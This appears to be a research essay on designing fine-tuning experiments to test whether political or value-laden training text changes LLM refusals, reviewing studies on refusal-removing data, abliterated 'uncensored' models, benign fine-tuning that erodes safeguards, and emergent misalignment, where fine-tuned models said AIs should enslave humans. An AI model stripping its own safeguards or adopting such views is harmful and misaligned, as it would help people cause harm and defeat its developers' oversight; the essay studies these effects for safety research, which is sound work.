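The same value could make some harms more likely and others less likely. Copies that placed more weight on power produced more hate speech and discrimination, but they were less likely to help with deception, physical violence or invasions of privacy. Hedonism was associated with more harmful sexual content, and achievement with less. Choi and colleagues relate many of these patterns to findings about people who hold the same values, which would fit persona-level coupling.

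They also trace some of the patterns to the training arguments. People who appealed to power in those arguments often said that violence must be prevented, and this artifact of the data might explain why the copies trained on power were less willing to help with violence. Ten values and 25 categories also give 250 possible associations, so about a dozen would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

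A bigger problem is that their starting model seems to have had few refusals to lose. For three categories of harm, they report average scores from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does exactly what the user wants):

| Category of harm | Starting model | Value-trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 4.31 | 4.10 |
| Deception | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| Political campaigning | 3.94 | 3.50 |

Choi and colleagues picked these categories because they had the strongest positive associations with some value, and tested copies of the model trained to prize that value. The trained copies scored slightly lower on hazard compliance, although an increase should have been easy to see here if value training generally caused one. The comparison is little evidence about a model with working safeguards, because the starting model was already too compliant to get much worse.

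Choi and colleagues then told the models to disregard the value in question. On adult content, this lowered the value-trained copies' score from 4.10 to 2.45, but the starting model's only from 4.31 to 3.96. They take the trained copies' larger drop as support for a link between values and safety. However, an instruction to be safe that didn't mention values had a similar effect, lowering the trained copies' score to 2.87 and the starting model's to 3.95. The training may have made the copies more responsive to both kinds of instruction.

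In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of models with stronger safeguards. They trained eight models from three families, Llama, OLMo and Mistral, on each of 15 values. Five of the eight had already received some instruction training. The values were traits that can show in a conversation, such as empathy, honesty, creativity and deception.

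Arora and colleagues took their data from four public collections of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to the same request and a label showing which one a person or model preferred. Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. The researchers had a language model list the values in every answer, then selected the pairs in which only one answer showed the target value. They treated that answer as the preferred one, even if the other was originally labelled as preferred.

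In a test on 500 harmful instructions, models refused less often after training on violence and deception, and more often after training on empathy, honesty, legality and privacy. Training on creativity unexpectedly reduced refusals even more than training on violence or deception did. This would be unlikely if a model's general character determined its refusals, since we would not expect a creative character to be less safe than a violent one.

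The way the pairs were selected could be a more mundane explanation. Some of the source collections pair harmful requests with one safe answer and one unsafe one. A refusal is rarely creative, so the "creative" answer in such a pair will often be the one that complies, while a polite refusal may well count as honest or empathetic. Arora and colleagues had reversed the original label in more than 60% of the pairs for violence and deception, so training probably rewarded many answers that the annotators had rejected as harmful. If so, parts of this value data were in effect refusal-removing data. Arora and colleagues don't test this explanation, and note only that the data for the positive values did not come strictly from safety collections.

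The amount of data also varied, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, so dataset size confounds any comparison between those two values. Label quality varied too. Human annotators found the target value in 99% of the violence answers they checked, but in only 38% of the empathy answers.

Another weakness of the refusal test is that Arora and colleagues combined the training with a prompt telling the model to express the target value. In the instruction-tuned models, most of the effect came from the prompt. The fully trained chat version of Mistral showed the target value in 2.8% of its answers before any intervention, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. The changes in refusals might therefore come mostly from telling a model to be violent or creative while asking it for something harmful. The published refusal figures are also averages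 over all eight models, including three that had no instruction training and that a crossed experiment would exclude.

Choi et al. and Arora et al. establish that training on values can change a model's responses to harmful requests in either direction, but they provide much weaker evidence that the values themselves cause the change.

### Separating position from other features

Similar confusions can arise with political text. Suppose right-leaning text raises hazard compliance and left-leaning text does not. Before attributing the difference to politics, researchers have to check that the right-leaning text wasn't also ruder, more extreme or less accurate. The next table uses an invented example to show how a right-leaning answer to the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" could vary in one feature at a time.

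| Feature changed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | A large rise would probably cost some low-paid workers their jobs, so any rise should be small. |
| Tone | Good question! I'd keep any rise small, because a big one would probably cost some low-paid workers their jobs. |
| Hostility | Only a fool could miss this: a large rise would probably cost some low-paid workers their jobs, so any rise should be small. |
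| Extremity | A minimum wage probably costs some low-paid workers their jobs, so the government should abolish it. |
| Falsehood | Every rise in history has doubled unemployment, so any rise should be small. |

Tone can change how far ideological text shifts a model. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their right-leaning answers in an assistant's tone, keeping the positions the same, the average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13. On the eight open questions, the rate of extreme answers fell from 28% to 2%. One possible reason is that the academic prose suggested a detached expert who doesn't mind giving offence, while the friendlier prose was closer to the model's usual character. If so, models infer a persona partly from tone, and a study that uses a single tone could attribute to political content an effect that depends on tone.

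A model's tone can also change without a comparable change in its political positions. Graham and colleagues gave the unmodified model a description of a free-market economist instead of examples. On topics outside economics, its answers sounded more academic, but their political positions changed less, and less consistently, than with the examples.

**Falsehood** is the feature with the clearest comparison, which comes from food safety rather than politics. Graham and colleagues wrote three sets of answers to the same 100 questions. The first was accurate and scientific, the second was meant to be equally accurate but used the voice of a wellness magazine, and the third was pseudoscience.

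| Food-safety answers | Pushback against dangerous delusions | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, scientific tone | 0.82 | 0% |
| Accurate, wellness tone | 0.58 | 0% |
| False | 0.10 | 69% |

Changing the tone alone made the model noticeably more likely to go along with a user's dangerous ideas, but didn't produce extreme opinions. Adding falsehoods made both outcomes far worse. The model trained on pseudoscience gave extreme views about race and gender more often than the one trained on right-leaning economics, even though its training text was only about food. It also lost 16.2 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, so some of the damage went well beyond its values.

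The steps between the three sets change more than one thing at a time. In Graham and colleagues' printed example, the scientific answer contains equations and named bacteria, while the wellness answer drops most of that and adds personal habits, such as checking the refrigerator with a thermometer. Even so, the size of the last step suggests that a dataset with many false claims could obscure any effect of politics. Left-leaning and right-leaning answers therefore need the same standard of fact-checking. Checking individual sentences also won't catch a one-sided selection of facts. Graham and colleagues trained another model on food supplement advertising that was one-sided even though research supported every claim, and the model's pushback fell to 0.59.

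**Hostility** is harder to isolate because researchers usually collect hostile political text from places where people are hostile. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Twitter replies to members of the US Congress, on posts from a moderated Reddit forum for changing people's minds, and on both together. Among posts that engaged with another person's view, 43.9% of the Twitter replies were uncivil, compared with 29.5% of the Reddit posts.

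The model fine-tuned on Twitter wrote arguments that averaged 0.35 for respect and 0.26 for compassion on automatic scores from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.53 for the model fine-tuned on Reddit. But its toxicity score was no higher (0.18 compared with 0.21). With few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning, toxicity was between 0.06 and 0.08 on both platforms' material. Fine-tuning on either platform seems to have made the writing more toxic, regardless of which one had the ruder posts.

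The study can't show that hostility caused these differences. The Reddit posts were on average about five times as long as the Twitter replies, and 76.8% of them were political, compared with 47.6% of the replies. They also came from a forum whose rules encourage reasoned argument. Researchers could better measure the effect of hostility by adding insults to one set of calm answers, as in the minimum-wage example, while keeping the claims, length and subject the same.

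Filtering is another option, but a toxicity classifier like the one Choi and colleagues ran on their training text would not flag a calmly worded lie or a polite proposal to abolish elections.

**Extremity** has had the least attention. None of these four studies varied how extreme the positions were while keeping everything else the same. Choi and colleagues used both extreme and realistic profiles, but pooled them to estimate the effect of each value. A left-leaning dataset with arguments for slightly higher taxes and a right-leaning one with arguments for abolishing the welfare state differ in strength as well as direction. If only the second raised hazard compliance, the reason might be that its positions were so unusual. To match the two sides, researchers could ask raters who know the country's politics to place each answer on a scale from mainstream to fringe.

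### Building the datasets

Crossing all of these features would take too many datasets and training runs. Two sides, with two settings each for tone, hostility, extremity and falsehood, would need 32 datasets, and combining each with both refusal settings would make 64 cells before adding any neutral or balanced text. A smaller design starts from calm, moderate, accurate answers on each side and changes one feature at a time, which needs only ten datasets, five for each side. It would miss effects that depend on two features together, such as hostility that matters only when the claims are also false.

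Some of the variants should have non-political counterparts. Researchers could add the same insults to gardening advice, or add errors at the same rate to answers about astronomy. If rude gardening advice raises compliance with hazardous requests as much as rude political text does, the political content isn't needed to explain the result.

The balanced text should answer every question as fully and directly as the partisan text does, because declining to take political positions is itself a kind of refusal, and text full of hedging might teach a model to decline more often. A single language model can write all the versions, which keeps their style similar. However, the fine-tuned model may also pick up the values of the model that wrote its data, a drawback Arora and colleagues raise about earlier work on empathy. Using the same model to write the text for every cell should at least spread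 that influence across the whole grid.

Some ideologies can't be cleanly separated from hostility towards a group or approval of political violence, because removing those parts would leave a different ideology. Researchers can still train a model on such text, but if the model then complies with more hazardous requests, the training data has directly taught it to approve of harm. Such an experiment is closer to training on the harmful datasets used to produce emergent misalignment than to testing whether politics affects refusal.

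## Refusal-removing data: what they change and how ideological text can act like them

Training on refusal-removing data seems to change what a model does about a harmful request more than whether it can tell that the request is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) compared three small models before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The researchers used a simple statistical classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones based only on each model's internal activity at the end of the request. After fine-tuning, the models complied with most harmful requests, but the classifier still scored above 0.97 in the later layers of all three (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The fine-tuning had therefore not erased the distinction, although a classifier can pick up information that plays no part in the model's answers.

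The makers of public "uncensored" models often remove more than refusals from their training data. According to *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful answers to programming requests, the Dolphin and OpenHermes models were trained on datasets without refusals or "AI moralisations", a model's remarks on the ethics of a request. Most such fine-tuned models were more harmful than the originals, though they often still gave warnings or suggested harmless alternatives. In a crossed experiment, removing moral remarks could directly change the values a model expresses, because the remarks are part of those values, and a researcher might attribute the change to the loss of refusals. Counting moral remarks in both the refusal-removing data and the benign control data would reveal the imbalance.

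### Removed, reinforced or relaxed

The grid compares copies trained on refusal-removing data with copies whose data leave refusals alone. This works only if the starting model refuses harmful requests to begin with, and published figures are a poor guide to whether it does. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests before any further training. But *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that what appears to be the same model refused 94% of prompts from other safety collections. The prompts or the scoring presumably explain the gap, so researchers need to measure the starting model on their own tests.

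Another design compares removing refusals with reinforcing them. Both groups of copies train on the same harmful requests, one with real answers and the other with refusals. Matching the requests exactly is useful, but refusals can fall in one group and rise in the other, and the difference between the groups doesn't show how much each group changed.

The error can be large, as Mushtaq and colleagues' results show. They fine-tuned two models to stop refusing general safety prompts, then measured refusals in other categories. In a second version, they added refusals from those categories to the training data, along with some harmless examples.

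| Refusal score (%) | Mistral: before | Refusals removed | Removed, others reinforced | Qwen: before | Refusals removed | Removed, others reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 98.0 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 45.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 34.5 | 85.0 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 51.5 | 17.0 | 21.0 |

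Mistral's refusals of cybersecurity prompts fell by 50 points from the starting model's level, 67%, to 17%. Measured against the copy with reinforced refusals, the fall would be 82 points, because that copy refused far more than the starting model. Using the reinforced copy as the baseline in a crossed experiment would exaggerate the main effect of refusal removal, and any effect on expressed values could come from the added refusals rather than the removed ones. Researchers who want to keep the exact match of requests can add a third row to the grid, so that there are copies with refusals removed, reinforced and left alone.

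A third kind of training reduces refusals only of harmless requests. For example, some models decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". A model that loses only those refusals should be no more willing to help with harm, so these data don't belong in the "refusals removed" row. If a team used them there, hazard compliance would hardly change and the test of the factor would fail.

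The last row of the table suggests that the two kinds of refusal can change independently. When Mushtaq and colleagues reinforced Mistral's refusals in the other categories, its refusals of harmless prompts still fell to 11.5%. I am wary of the absolute figures, though.

The model refused 42% of the "harmless" prompts, but in *Refuse without Refusal* the same model refused less than a third of the harmful prompts, so some of the "harmless" prompts may not have been harmless.

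### From refusal removal to values

If persona-level coupling works in both directions, copies that lose their refusals should also begin to express different values. When Betley, Evans and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in 2025, their experiments included a comparison of two kinds of fine-tuned GPT-4o, which Evans describes in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. One kind had learnt to answer novices' simple coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. The other had learnt to accept harmful requests, so it is close to the grid's cell with neutral text and refusals removed.

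The researchers asked both kinds of copies eight open questions, such as what they thought about humans and AIs. The copies trained on flawed code sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, or expressed admiration for Nazis. The copies trained to accept harmful requests almost never gave such answers. The copies trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests, far more than the copies trained to accept them did.

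This counts against the simplest version of coupling, in which a single scale from good to bad character determines both what a model says and what it will help with. A weaker version is still possible, because a model that refuses most harmful requests may still refuse fewer than it did before training, and extreme views about enslaving humans are very different from a preference for lower taxes. The flawed code also had little effect when the user had asked for it and given a reason, which suggests that the intent implied by the training answers matters as well as their content.

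In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow kinds of harmful data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Asking a model what kind of system it is would therefore be a poor substitute for testing its positions.

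Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread of lost refusals in their experiment emergent misalignment too, but they measured only whether the models refused. Mistral's refusals in the bias category, which used questions about religion, fell from 96.5% to 45%. This score doesn't measure whether the new answers were prejudiced, so it is little evidence about the model's values.

### Ko's two pairs

Ko measured positions directly, and his two pairs of original and "uncensored" models gave different results. On Ko's scale from −1 to +1, Bolt's score on Taiwan moved by at most 0.06, but the edited version was more likely to agree with both sides. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and on one direct question the probability that it would call Taiwan part of the People's Republic also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60.

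Ko nearly mistook this for a bias that the original Bolt's training had hidden. In a pilot with one answer per question, the edited Bolt switched to "yes" when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The full experiment used pairs of opposing statements, so that a general readiness to agree would largely cancel out, and the apparent bias disappeared.

In the Qwen pair, where the score rose by between 0.21 and 0.34, the edited model agreed less often with statements of the People's Republic's position. The original Qwen often refused to discuss politics, and 23 of its 27 open answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown were refusals. On three pairs of yes-or-no statements about 1989, the score rose from +0.09 to +0.52 in Traditional Chinese and from +0.06 to +0.67 in English. The stance moved furthest on this subject, which the original had mostly declined to discuss, though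 three pairs are very few.

Official phrasing also became less common without disappearing. The original Qwen called Taiwan an "inalienable" or "integral" part of China in 166 of 243 open answers, and the edited version did so in 115. Ko attributes the drop to Qwen's developer training some of the official messaging together with the refusals, so that removing the refusals also removed some of the messaging. Qwen's refusals were themselves political, so if Ko is right, a model that refuses only dangerous requests might show no such shift.

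Both edits changed the weights without adding any text, so new tone or subject matter can't explain the change in values. This is an advantage, but it also limits what we can predict about the grid from the pairs. Refusal-removing data contain answers with their own vocabulary, tone and sometimes opinions, so fine-tuning on them could shift expressed values where an edit would not. Bolt is also a weak test because the original refused only once in 243 open answers and, according to the publisher of the edited version, the edit took only partial effect in some of the weights. Its stable score is therefore not evidence that values would stay the same if refusals were removed from a model that often refuses.

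Other experiments that suppress refusals without training data have found side effects on judgement and style. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Llama's accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to about 60%, a drop of seven of 48 items, while random changes of the same size left it near 75%. In OLMo and Qwen, suppressing refusals had no larger effect than random changes did. A weaker intervention lowered Llama's accuracy by about 8 points although the model still refused 90% of the time, so moral judgements can change while refusals look nearly intact.

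*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found that Gemma and Qwen used fewer words expressing uncertainty once refusals were suppressed. Each model predicted whether share prices would rise or fall and wrote a sentence criticising its own decision. In those sentences, such words fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. The word list was fixed only after the run, so the result is exploratory. If political answers lose their hedges in the same way, a model could sound more partisan even if its positions had not changed.

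### Political answers that remove refusals by accident

Ideological text can itself act as refusal-removing data. Models trained to be cautious often decline political questions or qualify their answers so heavily that they take no position. A training example that answers such a question firmly teaches the model a political position, but it also teaches the model to answer questions it would otherwise have avoided. If this willingness to answer spreads to harmful requests, hazard compliance will rise in the cell with ideological text alone. Persona-level coupling predicts the same rise, so this side effect is the most important hidden confound in the design.

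In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how often each model refused political requests and how often it volunteered hedges or counterarguments when asked for one side. They used an existing set of paired requests from opposite sides of political disputes.

| Model | Refused | Volunteered hedges or counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% |
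| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% |

Models now fairly rarely refuse outright to help with one side of an argument, and hedging is the larger problem. A dataset of firm political answers could contradict the starting model's habits on a third or more of the prompts, even if the model refused hardly any of them. The figures cover only requests for this kind of help, and questions about the model's own opinion may well draw more refusals.

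In the same study, reticence and expressed values changed together during training. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to give substantive, even-handed help with political requests. Its refusals on the paired requests fell from 4% to zero, and its policy preferences moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where the same method places Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. This training run alone cannot show whether the preferences shifted because of the loss of reticence or the rewards for balanced framing.

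A model's reluctance to answer can also differ between the two sides. In Phan and colleagues' example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request, but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, declined election questions about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. Suppose a right-leaning dataset contains many criticisms of Islam and a left-leaning one contains as many criticisms of Christianity. The right-leaning text would then train away more refusals. If it also raised hazard compliance more, a researcher might blame conservative values, even though any text with the same number of formerly refused prompts would have had that effect.

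Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training a model on harmless examples it would at first have refused can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Training it to answer political questions it would have refused could therefore have the same effect.

Such spreading isn't inevitable. The re-aligned Snowdon model and the best technique in *Refusal Steering*, both described earlier, changed political behaviour while keeping nearly all refusals of harmful requests. The extent of the spreading seems to depend on the subject. When Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to stop refusing cybersecurity prompts, its refusals in the bias category fell by only 6 points, but they fell by 65.5 points when it was fine-tuned to stop refusing general safety prompts. Removing refusals of political prompts could have an effect anywhere in that range, so an experimenter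 can't assume it is small.

### Matching refusals before training

To control for this confound, researchers give every training prompt to the starting model before fine-tuning and record how often it refuses. They then choose prompts so that the refusal rate is the same in the neutral, balanced, left-leaning and right-leaning text. Sampling several answers per prompt is better than sampling one, because a model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next.

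The instructions that accompany a prompt also need to stay the same. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on political even-handedness, its score for substantive help with political requests fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. A refusal rate measured without such instructions would therefore be misleading for copies trained with them.

Counting only refusals would miss most of the reticence in the table above. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers without refusal, and failures such as irrelevant text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 100, where 0 is a complete refusal, 50 is a heavily hedged or indirect answer, and 100 is a direct answer, regardless of its accuracy or morality. Both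 use a language model as the judge, so researchers should check a sample by hand. Yadav and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the most common verdict of three judges on 97% of one model's answers but only 86% of another's.

Researchers can also apply the scale to the training answers. The difference between the two scores shows how much more or less direct the model is being trained to be. The figures below are invented.

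| Text | Starting model's answers | Training answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 97 | 99 | +2 |
| Balanced politics | 76 | 60 | −16 |
| Partisan politics | 76 | 98 | +22 |

The balanced and partisan texts here use the same questions, as in Graham and colleagues' datasets, so the starting model refuses both equally often. But training on the partisan text makes the model hold back less, while training on the balanced text makes it hold back more. Comparing the two would in effect compare removing refusals with reinforcing them, and the models trained on the partisan text might help with more harmful requests for that reason alone. Phan and colleagues warn of a similar effect in their own method, where rewarding balanced language by itself pushes a model towards hedging and refusal.

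Matching the scores takes some work on both the balanced and the neutral text. In the balanced text, researchers can state the evidence and trade-offs plainly, without apologising for the question. They can add to the neutral text harmless questions of judgement on which the starting model also hedges, such as which of two novels is better, and answer them firmly.

Dropping the political prompts that the starting model refuses outright is easier than matching them. At the refusal rates Phan and colleagues report, this would remove no more than about a tenth of a dataset's prompts, though the removed prompts would probably include the most contested subjects. Dropping every prompt that the model answers with a hedge would remove far more, and might leave only questions on which the parties hardly disagree.

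Some refused prompts may be harmful as well as political, and those don't belong in the ideological text. To separate them from prompts that are only political, Yadav and colleagues reduce a prompt to its topic and ask the model whether it can answer questions about that topic. They treat a refusal of this question as political censorship, because it contains nothing harmful. If the model refuses only the full prompt, the prompt may contain a harmful request, and an answer to that request would be refusal-removing data even if it were labeled ideological text.

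Equal refusal rates before training still don't guarantee equal effects. Wang and colleagues found that the starting rate alone poorly predicted how far the loss of refusals spread. Researchers should therefore also test the finished copies on harmless, non-political prompts that the starting model sometimes declines. If the partisan copies decline fewer of these than the neutral copies do, the ideological text has loosened refusals in general, and a rise in their hazard compliance isn't yet evidence for persona-level coupling.

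## Matched data volume and benign-data controls

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the dataset contains only questions the model would already have answered. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After training on Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2 7B Chat. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama-2 7B Chat.

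Nobody designed either collection to weaken refusals. If a team fine-tuned Llama-2 on partisan answers and the model's compliance with harmful requests rose by 15 points, the effect would be no larger than Alpaca's. Refusals weakened consistently more for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other kinds. If a model fine-tuned on partisan answers became more willing to write campaign material, the partisan content might therefore not be the cause, because training on recipes and grammar exercises could have had the same effect.

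### Why harmless data has this effect

Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 have the same weakness. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its score on an automatic measure of safety fell from about 5 to below 1. Much smaller datasets can also cause substantial damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the researchers picked 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety training. Fine-tuning on these did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, but harmful requests still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

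The usual explanation is forgetting. Fine-tuning makes the new answers more probable, and nothing in the new data trains the model to keep refusing. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on maths problems, sentiment labels or code, using several existing methods for preventing models from forgetting earlier tasks. These methods consistently preserved refusals better than ordinary fine-tuning. The most successful one replays stored harmful requests during training and penalises the model if its output scores on them drift from their original values. The results fit the forgetting account, but replaying safety examples would probably help whatever the cause.

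Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Hazard compliance rose far less than it did after training on the datasets' original answers. With the Dolly questions, it fell after the first pass through the data, then ended slightly above its starting level. The questions and the training procedure were the same, so the answers must have made the difference. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the newness of the content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. They tested only one small model, but if the result holds more widely, controls need to be as unfamiliar to the model as the ideological text is.

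Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a model on harmful examples and another on safety examples, and recorded the direction in which each copy's weights moved. As they trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. If fine-tuning simply undid a model's safety training, we might expect the weights to move clearly backwards along the safety direction. However, the safety direction came from an extra round of training on a public dataset, which may not resemble Alibaba's own safety training.

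For a crossed experiment, the timing of changes in the weights matters more than their direction. Early in training, the weights moved quickly in the harmful direction, but the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later, the weights moved more slowly, but the score collapsed. The effect of extra data on a model's safeguards may therefore depend heavily on how much training came before it.

The subject of the data may also matter. Hsiung and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, say that fine-tuning data similar to safety-training data can override a model's safeguards. Political questions are probably closer to safety-training data than gardening questions, since developers often train models to be careful about politics. If so, a control made of gardening answers would understate how much political text of any position weakens those safeguards.

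Qi and colleagues found that refusals generally weakened more with a higher learning rate and with smaller batches. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a batch is the group of examples that the model processes in each step.

Adding refusals to every cell would repair only part of the damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-rated answers was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before fine-tuning. Too many safety examples can also cause over-refusal, as in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment and those in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). In the crossed design, added refusals would also counteract the refusal-removing data. It is better to let the damage happen in every cell and measure it with a control.

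### A fixed budget of 2,000 examples

If every cell in the grid gets 1,000 neutral or ideological answers and the bottom row also gets 1,000 refusal-removing examples, the bottom row gets twice as much training as the top row. The difference between the rows then reflects both the content of the extra data and its volume.

The extra volume may hardly matter for hazard compliance, because refusal-removing data has such a large effect there, but the volume could matter a great deal for expressed values. In the invented example from earlier, removing refusals moved expressed values by 6 points on average. If 1,000 extra answers about cooking would have moved them by 5 points, only 1 point would be attributable to the loss of refusals.

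Unequal volume can also create an interaction. Suppose 1,000 partisan answers bring a model close to the kind of collapse that Wang and colleagues observed, while 1,000 neutral answers leave it further away. Another 1,000 examples of any kind might then make the ideological copy collapse but not the neutral one. The researchers would conclude that ideology matters more once refusals are gone, when the amount of training caused the difference.

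A fixed budget avoids this. Every copy trains on 2,000 examples, with 1,000 in an opinion slot and 1,000 in a refusal slot:

| Cell | Opinion slot (1,000 examples) | Refusal slot (1,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| N0 | Neutral answers to political questions | Ordinary requests, answered helpfully |
| I0 | Ideological answers to the same questions | Ordinary requests, answered helpfully |
| N1 | Neutral answers to political questions | Refusal-removing data |
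| I1 | Ideological answers to the same questions | Refusal-removing data |

Each of the four datasets appears unchanged in two cells. I0 and N0 have the same data in the refusal slot, so any difference between them can come only from the opinion slot. Likewise, N1 and N0 differ only in the refusal slot. The grid needs only 4,000 different examples, and the eight-cell version, with neutral, balanced, left-leaning and right-leaning text, needs 6,000.

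Earlier, neutral text meant text on non-political subjects. Here it means answers to the same political questions used in the ideological text, but these answers only explain and describe. If the question is whether the government should raise the minimum wage, a neutral answer might explain who sets it, whom it covers and when it last changed. Using the same questions makes the two kinds of text a closer match.

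Matching only the total number of examples would not work, because the amount of ideological data could still differ between cells. If I0 contained 2,000 ideological answers and I1 contained 1,000 plus 1,000 refusal-removing examples, the totals would match but I0 would have twice as much ideological data. Published datasets can be far more uneven. The largest of Arora and colleagues' value datasets was about a hundred times the size of the smallest.

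Under the fixed budget, half of every copy's training has nothing to do with politics, which may dilute the ideology, as in Graham and colleagues' mixed datasets. If researchers enlarge the opinion slot to compensate, they need to do so in all four cells.

### What else has to match

Two sets of 1,000 examples can contain very different amounts of text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If political answers and ordinary helpful answers both average 100 tokens but refusal-removing answers average 300, political answers make up half of the answer text when paired with ordinary answers (top row) but only a quarter when paired with refusal-removing answers (bottom row). When training gives every token equal weight, ideology could seem to matter less once refusals are gone simply because it makes up a smaller share of the training. Researchers should match both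 the total number of tokens and the spread of answer lengths within each slot.

Every cell should also get the same number of training steps. With 20 examples per step, 2,000 examples take 100 steps for each pass through the data. But some training software packs short examples together, so a dataset with shorter answers takes fewer steps. Keeping whichever saved version of each copy performs best would also give some copies more training than others. Researchers should fix the stopping point, learning rate and batch size in advance and use them for every cell.

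Fraser and colleagues' experiment is another reason to have one model write all the answers. If the starting model wrote the ordinary answers and a different model wrote the refusal-removing ones, only the second set would be new to the copies. The ordinary answers would then do little damage, so the control would underestimate the effect of further training. Even if one model writes all the answers, some will be more familiar than others. Researchers can check this by measuring the probability the starting model assigns to each word of the answers in each dataset.

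Format can matter even in harmless text. Fraser and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2024) concluded that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safeguards the most. This is a particular risk for balanced political text, because language models often set out arguments for and against as bullet points. If the partisan answers are written as paragraphs, the balanced ones should be too.

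Corresponding examples should come in the same order in every cell. Researchers can shuffle the 2,000 positions once and reuse that order. If the 50th example in I0 is an ideological answer about rent control, the 50th in N0 is a neutral answer to the same question.

Several research groups have developed scores that estimate how much each harmless example will damage a model's safeguards. Matching datasets on an uncorrected score could make their answer lengths less equal. Wang and colleagues found that, without a correction, these scores tend to be higher for examples with shorter answers, even though such examples don't always do more damage.

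### A ladder of controls

If right-leaning text seems to raise hazard compliance, the size of the effect depends on which copy researchers compare the right-leaning copy with. The table below lists five possible comparisons, from loosest to closest, using invented figures. The right-leaning copy complies with 8% of harmful requests, and all the fine-tuned copies have the same ordinary requests in their refusal slot.

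| Comparison | Hazard compliance | What the comparison rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (the starting model) | 2% | That the model was already this compliant | Any kind of further training |
| Generic chat data | 4% | The effect of further training in general | Political subject matter |
| Neutral answers to the same questions | 5% | The questions and their subject matter | Discussing opinions at all |
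| Balanced opinions | 5% | Discussing opinions | Taking a side, or answering more firmly |
| Left-leaning answers in the same tone | 8% | Taking a side, firmness and tone | The right-leaning position, or how unfamiliar it is to the model |

The right-leaning copy is 6 points above the starting model. As in the earlier example, 2 of those points also appear after other training, here on generic chat. Another point appears after training on neutral answers to political questions. The remaining 3 appear after training on either side's opinions, so none of the increase is specific to right-leaning text. A team that compared the right-leaning copy only with the starting model would have wrongly attributed the increase to conservatism.

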